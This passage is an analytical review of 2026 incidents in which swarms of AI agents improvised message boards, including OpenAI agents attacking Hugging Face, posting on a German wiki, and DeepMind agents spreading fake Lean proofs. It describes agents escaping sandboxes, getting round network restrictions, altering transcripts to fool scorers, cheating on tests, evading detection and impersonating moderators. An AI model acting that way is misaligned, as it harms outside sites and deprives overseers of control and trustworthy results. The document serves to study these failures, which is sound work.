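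Early news reports described a simpler event. Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* reported that a single agent "ran amok". Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* said that a group of models had hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. METR later put the number of agents at about 700. Many did try to get the answers, but more seem to have focused mainly on the scorer.

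The popular account had become more sinister by November, when Santos Paulo wrote that the swarm had organised a "conspiracy" to cheat and that AI agents would "stop at nothing" to reach their goal. The article's headline comes from Santos Paulo's claim that an agent "posted" the words "OH MY GOD!" when it found the board. METR gives those words as part of the agent's chain of thought, so the agent was not announcing anything to the others.

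The word "conspiracy" is partly right, because the agents planned together to cheat and often wrote in their reasoning that their actions were out of bounds. In the transcripts METR checked for this, no agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

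But a conspiracy usually has a settled group and a secret plan. The attack grew out of one agent's search for a dataset, and most of the agents that joined at the peak apparently had no assignment. The board's busiest organiser was not among the leaders.

At least two agents limited what they would do, so "stop at nothing" does not describe every agent. One saw that another had uploaded malicious datasets, judged this harmful, and decided to stay out of it entirely. Another kept using stolen access but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk.

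A third agent had gained the use of an email account and asked the board for consent to email a dataset's owner and ask for access. Agent 38148c, apparently the same one that had posted the Hugging Face logins, vetoed the email as social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access. The agent that had asked for consent dropped the idea.

Some agents in these cases recognised limits, and one persuaded another to respect them, but they were exceptions. Most of the agents active that day did not stop, and METR found that ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did. Even the agent that vetoed the email had already helped start the attack.

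Santos Paulo also presents the altered records as a sign that AI may deceive "us". METR found that whenever agents reasoned about altering their transcripts, their aim was to fool the scorer. In their chains of thought, they wrote openly about what they were doing. OpenAI likewise reports little evidence that the agents tried to thwart human reviewers.

In a few cases, agents lied to people outside OpenAI. As a typical example of the most serious cases, METR cites an agent that proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a misleading description, which someone there might have read and believed. Still, the evidence shows agents trying to pass a test by cheating, not a general effort to deceive the people in charge of them.

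### A warning or an outlier?

Hugging Face reported the break-in on July 16, five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility, and recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, so it is very unlikely that the attack was invented or staged. Some people suspected a publicity stunt when OpenAI first disclosed the incident. Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins as saying that if he had committed criminal hacking, lawyers would have written his press release instead of his marketing team. That was a fair criticism of the announcement's tone.

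After the investigations came out, much of the criticism was about the language used to describe the agents. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a widely read article about the rise and fall of "agent civilizations". In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar agrees with the neuroscientist Anil Seth that Patel made the agents sound too human, with phrases such as "giddy with excitement" and "sacrificed themselves". Haldar would prefer an account closer to a crash report. Ann Dooms, a professor at VUB in Brussels, also criticised the talk of civilisations and said OpenAI had encouraged it.

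The criticism of "sacrificed themselves" is a good one, because many of the volunteers thought they had little to lose. But the agents themselves wrote about sacrifice and the "collective", so Patel did not invent the vocabulary.

Rao suggests taking such words seriously but not literally. He compares the agents to Cutie, a robot in an Isaac Asimov story that runs a space station competently because it falsely believes that it serves a "Master". Similarly, an agent that writes "We should obey collective" may then do as it is told, whether or not the phrase correctly explains what is happening inside the model. Establishing that the agents coordinated therefore doesn't require deciding whether they felt loyalty.

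Haldar's larger claim is that the hack was a systems problem more than a problem of alignment, which means getting a model to pursue what its developers want. On Haldar's view, the main lessons would concern sandboxes and monitoring. Both clearly failed, but those failures do not explain why hundreds of agents joined an attack that many of them recognised as out of bounds.

Cotra is far more worried, and her personal view goes much further than METR's report. She calls the incident possibly "the clearest warning shot we ever get". Platformer reported on a post in which she described what had surprised her, including the number of agents, the number of message boards, and the agents that volunteered to end their runs early. Compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, she wrote, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She fears that more capable agents could cooperate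 in the same way while trying to deceive people, and could keep a hidden foothold inside an AI company.

The July agents cooperated on a large scale for several days, which gives some support to the first part of this argument. They give much less support to the second part, because they were not trying hard to hide from people and they failed at their main goal. Cotra answers that they could easily have aimed their efforts at people instead of at the scorer. That is a prediction about agents with different goals, and the July records can't confirm it.

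OpenAI also calls the incident a "warning shot" and describes it as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. In its technical report, however, it calls the incident an "outlier scenario", meaning a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. A rare accident can still be a warning, but its importance depends on how rare the combination remains.

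OpenAI has some evidence for its more reassuring view. After the incident, it built a test to measure how often a model attacks computer systems outside its task during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its public products. The result is preliminary and comes from the company's own test, but it suggests that the setting mattered a great deal.

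Other evidence suggests that the July board was not a one-off. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to make various kinds of unauthorised message boards since at least May. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told Santos Paulo that swarms of OpenAI agents had also attacked other companies, in incidents "OpenAI never told anyone about". The article gives no details that would let a reader check this claim. METR could not settle whether there was a broader pattern, because that question was outside its agreed scope.

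## Why the agents began writing to one another

OpenAI's technical report calls the first notes on its server an "emergent" message board. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) describes agents communicating "spontaneously and voluntarily". Nobody asked the agents to write to one another, so these words are right in that respect. But OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents, and had trained the internal research model specifically to be persistent and to collaborate. "Unprompted" is a safer word because it leaves open how much the agents' training and surroundings led them to communicate.

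### OpenAI's explanation

In some training tasks, a model can use OpenAI's collaboration tool to share the work with a few helper agents. Collaborating helps in these tasks, so the model learns to do it. OpenAI believes its models then carried the habit over to tasks where they had no such tool.

Researchers call this generalisation, and it can produce behaviour that developers did not intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Similarly, a model that earns rewards while using a collaboration tool might learn to use that tool, or it might learn to look for other agents and use any channel that reaches them. Its developers could not tell which it had learned as long as the tool was available.

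OpenAI also describes how messaging started in tasks without the tool. An agent would leave a note or a file in shared storage, often as a reminder to itself or to test the system. Another agent would find it, infer that other agents existed, and realise that they could use the storage to collaborate. In a made-up example that OpenAI calls highly representative, an agent writes its answer to question 12 into a web address on a shared page and asks for the answer to question 19. If an exchange like this helps an agent pass, reinforcement learning makes the agent's actions in that run, including its use of messages, slightly more likely in future.

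The known cases fit this account only partly. The July board grew out of test folders, but the agent that started it had already noticed other agents through their use of the package server. The May 12 note was a request from the start. The agent that wrote it seems to have had little hope of a reply, because its chain of thought about leaving a note ended with "but likely no".

Nobody outside OpenAI has checked the claim about reinforcement, and METR's investigation did not cover it. One researcher told METR's investigators, though, that the agents' training in collaboration might explain why they treated requests on the board as instructions.

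### What changed during training

OpenAI used AI monitors to search the chains of thought from one of the training runs behind the internal research model. It found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but more serious forms, such as sharing data that agents were not meant to share, rose sharply. OpenAI describes agents' use of improvised channels in training as rare, so the rise probably started from a very low level.

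Reinforcement could make a rare habit common. Suppose that one run in 1,000 leaves notes, that these runs earn twice as much reward as the others, and that each round of training makes a habit more or less common in proportion to its reward. The odds that a run leaves notes then double every round. About 3% of runs leave notes after five rounds, and about half do after ten. If leaving notes earns no extra reward, the share stays at one in 1,000.

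Real training is much messier than this, but the flat overall rate suggests that unauthorised communication in general didn't help the agents much. The more serious kinds may have been more useful, and so may have gradually replaced idle notes.

But the serious kinds could also have become more common without any change in the model. OpenAI trained the internal research model while agents were using the old board, and the server kept their notes. As the notes piled up, later agents were more likely to find one worth answering.

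OpenAI's responders wiped the server on July 6, but agents were writing to one another again two days later, so leftover messages can't explain the renewed messaging. It doesn't prove that the habit came from training either, because the new agents still had a shared server and impossible tasks.

The agents may also have begun writing to one another partly because they learned to probe their surroundings. OpenAI found that they did this more as one of the training runs went on. In one case, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent gained access it was not meant to have, changed the time and was rewarded. Agents that learn to search like this will find shared storage, and any notes in it, more often, even if they have learned nothing about collaboration.

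### How habits spread in reinforcement learning

The LessWrong post *Physics of RL* starts from the hypothesis that any pattern of thought that correlates with high reward will become more common during training. If so, a habit can spread without being useful. For example, persistent agents might pass more tasks and also leave more notes. Rewarding their success would then make notes more common even if nobody answered them.

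The post uses a mathematical toy model to study when training produces models that think about the reward itself. It suggests that more varied training makes this more likely, even if such thinking is very rare at first. The same could be true of looking for other agents, since that might help with many kinds of task, while a trick specific to one task helps only with that task. This is only an analogy, because the toy model was not about communication. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* examines how a model's starting point affects what it learns, including "rich-get-richer dynamics". If real training works this way, a model that already tends to collaborate would learn to do so more easily.

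There is better evidence that models can learn to cheat on some tasks and then cheat on others. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) tested models on four games with loopholes, which the models often learned to exploit without being told to. In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a varied set of coding tasks that the models could pass by cheating. Both models also learned to cheat on new tasks with a different structure.

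This makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible, because it shows that a habit learned in one setting can appear in quite different ones. But these experiments were about cheating. A direct test would train agents to talk through one channel, remove it, and see whether they looked for another.

### Impossible tasks and long runs

Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym had not been solved by any OpenAI model. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

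Some of the 198 tasks may be very hard but not impossible. However, METR reports that ExploitGym's creators think 30% to 40% of the target programs, well over 22%, can't be broken into through the specified weakness. Agents may have passed some of these tasks another way, since OpenAI's scorer did not check how they obtained the flag.

The 93% figure is a correlation, though a very strong one. An agent with an impossible task has a reason to ask for help, but it also keeps working after other agents have finished, so it has more time to find the board. The need for help seems to matter as well as the extra time, because the agents behind the May 12 note and the main July board asked for help when they were stuck.

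Impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation, because most agents that had them apparently never used the board. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents. If it spread just 20,000 of them evenly across the tasks, about 4,400 would have had one of the 198 unsolved tasks, but only about 1,200 agents used the board.

Part of the difference may be how much reasoning the agents could do. OpenAI gave them a range of limits, some far higher than its public products allow. Agents that reasoned more were more likely to take part in the board.

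The strength of this evidence depends on what OpenAI compared. If it compared the limits it had set, and it set them regardless of the task, the result is fairly good evidence that longer runs led to more messaging. If it compared how much reasoning the agents did, the messaging could instead have caused the extra reasoning, because reading and answering thousands of messages takes a lot of reasoning.

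### What the hundredfold fall measured

OpenAI reported that a model broke into systems outside its task one-hundredth as often with the software and instructions of OpenAI's public products as with the short, generic instructions it uses to test research models. This result doesn't measure how often agents message one another.

This figure does not measure how often the agents would have written to one another. Agents could post on the July board without breaking into anything, so the figure would presumably leave out an agent that only asked for help there. Messaging may well have fallen too, because the instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, encourage models to stay within bounds, but OpenAI has not published a figure for messaging.

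The comparison also changed both the software and the instructions, so it can't show which mattered. OpenAI's technical report attributes the result to Codex's software and instructions in one place and to ChatGPT's in another. Still, a habit of leaving messages might also depend heavily on the setting.

### A shared folder with one note in it

Eichhorn and colleagues came closer to testing the causes separately. They gave five copies of a model eight mathematical functions each. For each function, an agent could choose a limited number of inputs and see the results, then had to predict the function's other values. Its score depended only on its own predictions. The instructions mentioned a message board but did not mention other agents or ask the agent to post.

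The 13 models tested varied widely in how much they posted. When all five agents had the same functions and eight tries at each, groups of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra posted about 35 messages per run, while GPT-6 Luna posted none. Three of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, also posted none. Google's Gemini 4 Argon posted about 29 messages and benefited most. Its average score rose from 0.629 without the board to 0.943 with it, out of a maximum of 1.

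All the models were in the same situation, so the differences must come from the models themselves. Better models generally posted more, but ability does not fully explain the differences. Argon did only slightly better when working alone than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which posted about five messages per run.

The researchers also varied how many functions the agents had in common. With 16 tries per function, groups of GPT-6.1 Sol posted between three and four messages before first reading one from another agent, whether they shared all their functions or none. After that, they posted about 32 more if they shared all their functions and about 8 more if they shared none. The agents didn't need to know that replies would be useful before they started writing, but they went on to write much more when the replies were useful. This supports the part of OpenAI's account in which a useful exchange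 encourages more messages, although here the effect occurred within a single run, with no training.

In another version, Eichhorn and colleagues removed the board and gave the agents a shared folder that their instructions did not mention. It contained one file, in which an invented "Agent 006" asked others to share their data. With four or eight tries per function, agents running Sol and Astra wrote messages in every run. Luna agents never wrote back, although 149 of 150 saw the request. Some Fable agents decided that the request was irrelevant or might not be trustworthy.

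When the folder was empty, no agent tried to communicate. This is probably the experiment's most useful result for understanding the July board, because it suggests that agents are much more likely to communicate when a note already exists. It also fits the way hundreds of agents joined the July board after one had started it. But it doesn't explain why an agent would write the first note. The agents in the experiment had solvable tasks and at most 160 steps, whereas the agent that started the main July board had worked for hours on a task it thought was impossible. Nobody had told the experiment's agents to stay away from the folder either, so answering the note broke no rule.

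More resources had opposite effects in the two settings. In the folder experiment, agents wrote less when they had 32 tries per function, and in the board version some reasoned that 32 tries were enough to manage alone. OpenAI's agents were more likely to use the board when they reasoned more. This is probably because extra tries help an agent solve a problem by itself, whereas OpenAI's agents had a problem with no solution, so more reasoning couldn't solve it.

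### Separating the causes

Similarity between the agents is another possible cause. METR noticed that agents often understood very short messages at once, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models and had similar tasks. Some GPT-5.6 Sol agents joined a board made mostly by the internal research model, so the agents did not have to be exact copies. Both models came from OpenAI, however. Eichhorn and colleagues tested only groups of copies and acknowledge that shared training may have helped the copies communicate.

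To separate the causes, an experimenter would need to change one at a time and count the messages:

| Possible cause | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Training with the collaboration tool | Two versions of a model, only one of which had this training |
| Reinforcement of messaging | Versions saved early and late in training, each starting with empty storage |
| Impossible tasks | The same kind of task with and without a solution |
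| Long runs | Short and long limits, set at random |
| Notes from other agents | Empty storage and storage with one note in it |
| Similarity between agents | Groups of copies and groups of different models |

Testing the causes in combination would also help, because some may matter only together. For instance, a longer run may make little difference to an agent that can solve its task, and an impossible task may not lead to messages if the agent has to stop after ten minutes.

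Outside researchers could make the last four comparisons with public models. The first two require access to a developer's training. OpenAI is in the best position to make those two, because it still has saved versions of the internal research model in restricted storage.

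## The agents that used a German wiki

While some agents were leaving notes on OpenAI's package server, others were posting on public websites, mostly on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers behind collusion.wiki published their findings on September 4, 2026, and Seetharaman and Satter broke the story for Reuters the same day in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*.

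These agents were looking up statistics, not trying to break into anything. They seem to have started helping each other mainly because they were short of time.

### Seventeen seconds to answer

The researchers worked out the tasks from what the agents wrote. An agent usually got five questions about figures such as wages from US census data. One agent had nearly 16 minutes for the first question, then a break of about 43 minutes when it could search the web but didn't know the next question. After that, it had about a minute per question. Cornelißen (2026), in *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen*, found time limits as short as 13 seconds in the posts.

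Later groups of agents got the same questions as earlier ones, so the earlier groups could tell them what to expect, just as pupils who sit an exam in the morning can tell those who sit it in the afternoon.

On June 16, an agent that signed itself GrocerySequenceAgentApr27 reported a question about Nevada with a 17-second deadline. It wrote "Answer = 20,369" and said the states had come up in the order Georgia, Arkansas, Nevada. Twenty minutes later, AgentProbeAssistantX2027 posted that its group had also received the Nevada question, with 30 seconds to reply, and had "answered 20,369 instantly".

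The matching number proves little, because the question has one right answer and two agents would both give it even if they had never communicated. The speed is better evidence that the second agent had help, though it could have looked up every state's figure during its break. The order of the states may have been as useful as the answer, because an agent that knows Nevada comes third can have the number ready before the timing starts.

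Most questions seem to have been answerable, unlike many of the July agents' tasks, so agents don't need an impossible task to start writing to each other. Cornelißen found at least one exception, a question that asked for an education figure to two decimal places, which the agents could not get with the access they had.

OpenAI meant these agents to read the web but not write on it. Their sandbox allowed the type of request that loads a page and blocked the type that normally submits a form. Willison explains that DseWiki's software, which is more than 20 years old, did not distinguish between the two, so an agent could edit a page by loading a suitable address.

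It is unclear how the agents found this particular wiki. Willison suggests that training may have taught the model where to look. In their own search, the researchers asked Kimi K3, a model from a different company, which forums and early wikis would accept edits in this way. It listed DseWiki's family of software second among the wikis, so OpenAI's agents might also have known about the software without any message from another agent. That would not explain why so many of them settled on the same site.

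### From May 11 to July 2

Most of these dates come from collusion.wiki. Willison adds the clean-up on June 2 and the size of the surge.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 11 | Agents make their first known attempt to edit a public wiki |
| May 24 | Agents first post on DseWiki, mostly lists of useful links |
| June 2 | A moderator removes their posts |
| June 16 | Agents begin messaging each other openly and make about 13,000 edits within a week |
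| June 19 | An agent makes a backup page to escape the moderator's deletions |
| June 20 | An agent posts a way around a network restriction, and another reports 14 minutes later that it worked |
| June 21 | Network addresses linked to OpenAI first visit the wiki |
| June 22 | The agents abruptly stop |
| June 26 | 33 addresses linked to OpenAI visit |
| July 1–2 | Agents make a last few edits, on a different topic |

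The June 20 exchange is probably the clearest sign that a message on the wiki changed what its reader did. That assumes the second agent told the truth, which nobody outside OpenAI can check.

During the surge, the agents traded answers, tried to predict which questions would come next, and posted regular signals to find out when their runs would end. The moderator deleted pages by hand every evening, at most about 100 a day, while the agents were adding about 400. The agents created about 4,584 pages in all, according to Cornelißen, while DseWiki's users had made 2,640 since 2001.

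The agent that made the backup page had noticed that the moderator was deleting pages alphabetically, so it gave the page a name beginning with "ZZZ". Names on OpenAI's package server began with "zz" for a different reason, so the similar names are weak evidence of a connection.

Several published accounts get the dates wrong. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, wrote that agents used DseWiki for roughly two months, but their first and last posts were at most 39 days apart, and most came in one week. Two summaries from the OECD's incident monitor, which are labelled as machine-written, contain much larger errors. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (OECD, 2026) dates the events to "spring 2024", and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (OECD, 2026) describes them as "starting May 2023". Anyone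 relying on these summaries could mistake one incident for two and place both in the wrong years.

The second summary also places the incident in Germany. DseWiki is German only in its language. Helmut Leitner runs it from Graz, in Austria.

### Tracing the posts to OpenAI

The researchers concluded that AI agents wrote the posts because the posts appeared at superhuman speed and focused on the kind of technical question that companies use to train and test models. They needed several more clues to link the agents to OpenAI.

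About half of the names, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26", suggested a connection to OpenAI. The names alone are weak evidence of a connection, since anyone can type any name on a public wiki.

The network addresses were a little more useful. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that 98.5% of the suspected edits on DseWiki came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other companies. The researchers also found related traffic from ChatGPT-User, the service that OpenAI uses to fetch web pages.

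The strongest clue was the timing of visits from addresses linked to OpenAI. The first came on June 21, and the agents stopped the next day. OpenAI may have shut them down, as the researchers believe, or their training or test may have ended. But a scheduled ending wouldn't explain why 33 such addresses visited a nearly abandoned programming wiki four days later.

The link was still far from obvious in the logs. In *How good are slop vestigators*, AI models investigated the same logs without being told what had happened. OpenAI's models often recognised a swarm of agents, but were much worse than other companies' models at tracing it to an AI company. They did about equally badly when the experimenters altered the logs to point to Anthropic, so there was no clear sign that they were protecting OpenAI.

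OpenAI acknowledged on September 5 that its agents had used wiki sites as improvised message boards, according to *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026), a Reuters report published by Tuoi Tre News. The company did not say which model the agents ran on, how many agents there were, or when it had learned of the activity.

### Why this was probably a different group

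OpenAI says the wiki incident was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack, and the evidence points the same way. The wiki agents were answering questions about statistics and had OpenAI's permission to read the web, while the Hugging Face attackers were taking a hacking test and had to escape their sandbox to reach the internet. Almost all of the wiki agents' posts also came before June 22, more than two weeks before OpenAI launched that test.

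Some accounts treat the agents that used the wiki and the agents that attacked Hugging Face as one group. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) says that the same agents escaped, took over DseWiki and "also attacked Hugging Face's platform". Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) makes a smaller mistake when it says that the wiki agents were probably in a test of their hacking abilities.

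There is good evidence that the wiki edits and the notes on OpenAI's package server came from different runs with different tasks, but much weaker evidence about whether the models were related. The first wiki edit came one day before the first note on the package server, and similar training could have produced both habits. The researchers are not sure whether the wiki agents were being trained or tested.

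### Counting the posts

The researchers counted about 18,000 posts across six wikis, including roughly 17,000 on DseWiki. Reuters' "more than 15,000" is a cautious figure for DseWiki alone. Ars Technica wrongly put all 18,000 on DseWiki. A September 9 letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) raised the total to "nearly 20,000".

The public dataset is smaller. Cornelißen counted 14,666 edits in it, 13,403 of them on DseWiki. The other wikis account for the remaining 1,263, which is close to the 1,000 or so implied by the researchers' round numbers, so nearly all the missing posts must be from DseWiki. They may be missing partly because DseWiki guarantees to keep an edit only if it is longer than 64 characters.

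None of these figures is a count of messages between agents. Many of the early posts were just lists of links, and when an agent corrected its own page, that counted as another edit.

The number of agents is even less certain. Ars Technica reports 3,700 different names, but one agent could use several names, and several agents could share one. METR matched names to runs for the package server, but the wiki researchers could not, so the "thousands of AI agents" in Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) is a plausible guess.

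### What the edit histories leave out

The wiki's edit history is good evidence of what the agents wrote and when. It survived the moderator's deletions, and the researchers used it to rebuild the deleted pages (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026).

Only a reply shows that another agent read a post, so an unanswered post may have helped many agents or none. The wiki's history also can't show how many of the agents' correct answers came from the wiki, because the answers went to OpenAI.

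The missing chains of thought matter most for claims about motive. Nolan wrote that the agents "attempted to conceal themselves from humans", and cited the backup page. That page was public, and another post gave its location. Its obvious purpose was to keep the notes available. The agent may not have known that a person was making the deletions, since it described them only as a "sweep".

Other posts are harder to explain as innocent. Some agents impersonated the wiki's moderators, and Reuters reported messages about evading detection and using Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. These show that the agents meant to get past something, which could have been a person, an automatic block or OpenAI's monitoring. METR could check what the July agents intended by reading their reasoning, but outside researchers can't do this for the agents on the wiki.

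It is also unclear whether the agents understood that they were not supposed to write on the web. Those that discussed ways around the sandbox clearly knew about some of its limits. An agent that only found a page of answers and added its own might have thought the wiki was part of the task. Its chain of thought might show whether it did.

### Who knew, and when

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge academic who read some of the messages, told Reuters that they resembled the work of "some sort of underground network". Anyone could read the wiki, though Nolan called it a "private message board". It also published its visitors' network addresses, which is how the researchers spotted OpenAI's visits.

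Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, described the activity as "undetected until late August", which is when the outside researchers found it. However, the moderator had been removing the posts since June 2. For most of that month, the moderator knew far more about the posts than the public did, but did not know they came from OpenAI.

It is less clear when OpenAI found out. The visits suggest that some of its staff knew by late June, but Reuters' sources said in early September that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago", which sounds more like July or August. Both could be true if the staff who saw the wiki in June did not tell OpenAI's leaders. Something similar happened with the package server in May.

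The first public report came more than ten weeks after the agents suddenly stopped. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack, published on August 26, did not mention the wiki. A spokesperson later said the wiki activity was unrelated and would not have belonged in that account. This is a reasonable explanation for why OpenAI left it out there, but not for why the company published nothing about it elsewhere.

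OpenAI had acknowledged to Congress, in a footnote, "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026". The Office of Representative Casar quoted the footnote in a letter and complained that OpenAI had declined to describe or count the activities. The footnote could refer to the wiki, the package server or both.

Four people told Reuters that some people at OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted efforts to investigate more widely. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation, but this denial does not cover other staff. In its September 5 statement, the company said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour during training and testing, and promised its own framework.

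That is partly true. Nolan reports that no US law required OpenAI to disclose the incident. The European Union's AI Act does require developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. The European Commission confirmed on September 7 that it had received a report about the wiki, but would not say when.

The word "secret" therefore fits OpenAI's handling of the incident better than the agents' messages. Leitner ended 25 years of open editing on September 4 and now requires a password.

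### More sites, with weaker evidence

Within hours of the first report, volunteers began searching for more posts. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere. By September 10, a group he belonged to had traced likely activity to at least 14 sites, according to Axios, and the original researchers had added 10 to their report. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) gave a third total. The lists overlap, so adding the totals would count some sites twice.

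Nolan describes three of the finds in some detail:

| Site | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| A high school teacher's chemistry wiki | Nearly 30 edits between May and July, with links to help with tasks |
| Simple text-sharing sites | More than 100 messages about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa |
| Vanderbilt University's public traffic log | Traces of queries for FBI crime data, after tens of thousands of requests for one news page |

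Of these, the text-sharing sites are the best evidence of coordination, because agents there worked on the same task and exchanged many messages. The Vanderbilt log shows that agents left readable traces, which were not necessarily messages. The same researchers found that agents had queried the FBI's crime statistics using other people's access keys that had been left exposed online. They stressed that the agents "did not hack a private FBI database", since the figures were public.

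All of these are suspected cases. Axios reported that most of the volunteers' finds consisted of only a handful of posts, that much of the evidence had no independent confirmation, and that OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. Reuters' account of OpenAI's statement refers to "wiki sites" in the plural, so the company may have meant some of the other sites in the first report, but it did not name them.

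Searching for familiar names and phrases can also turn up imitations, because anyone could copy the agents' posts once the researchers had published them. A post reliably dated before September 4 is therefore much better evidence than a later one.

### What Wikimedia found

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, checked its own sites and reported on October 5 that it "believes" OpenAI operated the agents behind several kinds of activity. This is another suspected case, but Wikimedia has better evidence than volunteers do because it could examine its own server records. OpenAI did not respond to Greig's requests for comment (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*).

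The agents edited Wikimedia's wikis without the approval Wikimedia requires for bots. Almost all the edits were tests, though a few may have been attempts to use a citation tool to fetch data from other sites. The agents also made millions of automated requests, which Wikimedia said "may have contributed" to a partial outage of one of its services in May. Wikimedia found no evidence that the agents had compromised its systems or data.

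Greig wrote that the edits "were not published". Wikimedia made a narrower claim, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), that the edits did not go to pages "with visibility to general readers". The headline of TechSpot's *Wikipedia says rogue AI agents from OpenAI edited its private wikis* makes a different mistake, because a page on a public wiki is not private just because few people visit it.

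Some agents wrote notes about their tasks on Etherpad, a public note-taking tool that Wikimedia hosts, but Wikimedia said this "did not appear to turn into coordination". These agents could leave messages, just as those on DseWiki could, but apparently no other agent acted on what they wrote.

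## Reports about agents from other developers

In July 2026, agents running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 also improvised a channel by leaving messages through a shared account on GitHub, a public site for software projects. A larger experiment at Google DeepMind often comes up in the same discussions, but its agents used channels the researchers had given them.

### Google DeepMind's mathematics agents

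Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind published their experiment in September 2026 as *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. Clark reports in *Import AI 472* that they ran 100 agents, all on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and gave them 71 mathematical problems. The problems ranged from simple exercises to unproved conjectures.

The agents had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The researchers told them to collaborate and warned that any agent caught bypassing the checks would get no credit. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, a problem closed to the other agents as soon as one agent submitted an accepted proof.

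The agents had a public bulletin board, direct messages and a shared library that automatically published every accepted proof. They could also send bug reports and complaints to the organisers, but nobody monitored these during the run.

In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 problems honestly. Then an agent called prover-theta found that it could redefine the symbols in a problem so that the statement became trivially true. The scorer accepted the result, and the library published it. Agents browsing the library for good techniques worked out the trick and copied it. Within 27 minutes, agents had closed the other 34 problems with fake proofs.

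Clark suggests that agents badly want to tell one another how to cheat. The start of this episode is weak evidence for that, because the library published prover-theta's fake proofs whether or not prover-theta wanted to share them. The direct messages in which agents later passed on the trick are better evidence.

Fake proofs spread quickly through the problems, although only 14 agents cheated. Nine did so readily, and five refused at first but then gave in. Another 24 opposed the cheating and 62 never noticed it, so 24 of the 38 agents that knew about the trick (63%) declined to use it. The Next Web overstates the result by writing that the instruction not to cheat "failed entirely". tbreak, a technology site, reports that similar groups of cheats, converts and whistleblowers appeared in other runs of the experiment.

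The five converts reacted to what other agents did. One saw fake proofs go unpunished and decided that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". Others changed their minds while trying to solve problems honestly, after cheats closed those problems. This is coordination in the broad sense that agents adjusted to one another, but they were competing for the same problems and had no common plan.

Agents that opposed the fake proofs used the same channels. One called prover-beta inspected the library, wrote to three other agents that they had been "swindled", and stopped work in protest. Another, prover-rho, tested the trick privately, refused to submit a fake proof, posted a public warning and quit. None of these opponents could remove a fake proof or reopen a problem.

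| Channel | Part in the cheating | Part in the opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Shared library | Published fake proofs that others copied | Let agents inspect the fakes |
| Direct messages | Later carried the trick between agents | Carried warnings to particular agents |
| Bulletin board | None reported | Carried public warnings |
| Complaints to the organisers | None reported | Received complaints that nobody read until afterwards |

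The Next Web argues that cutting off communication would have removed the opposition without preventing the cheating. This is only partly convincing. Prover-theta found the trick on its own, so at least one agent would still have cheated. But other agents learned the trick from the library, and fewer of them would probably have cheated without the library. Finding out how many fewer would require a run without it.

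Paglieri and colleagues also contrast their open channels with the hidden ones in other recent cases, where few agents objected, according to tbreak. But the agents' incentives differed too. The DeepMind agents could solve many of their problems honestly, and every fake proof took a problem away from the honest agents, which gave them a reason to complain. On OpenAI's July board, most agents had impossible tasks, and one agent's cheating did not stop another from passing.

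Because the researchers provided the channels, the experiment doesn't show whether Gemini agents would make one themselves.

### A shared GitHub account in a British test

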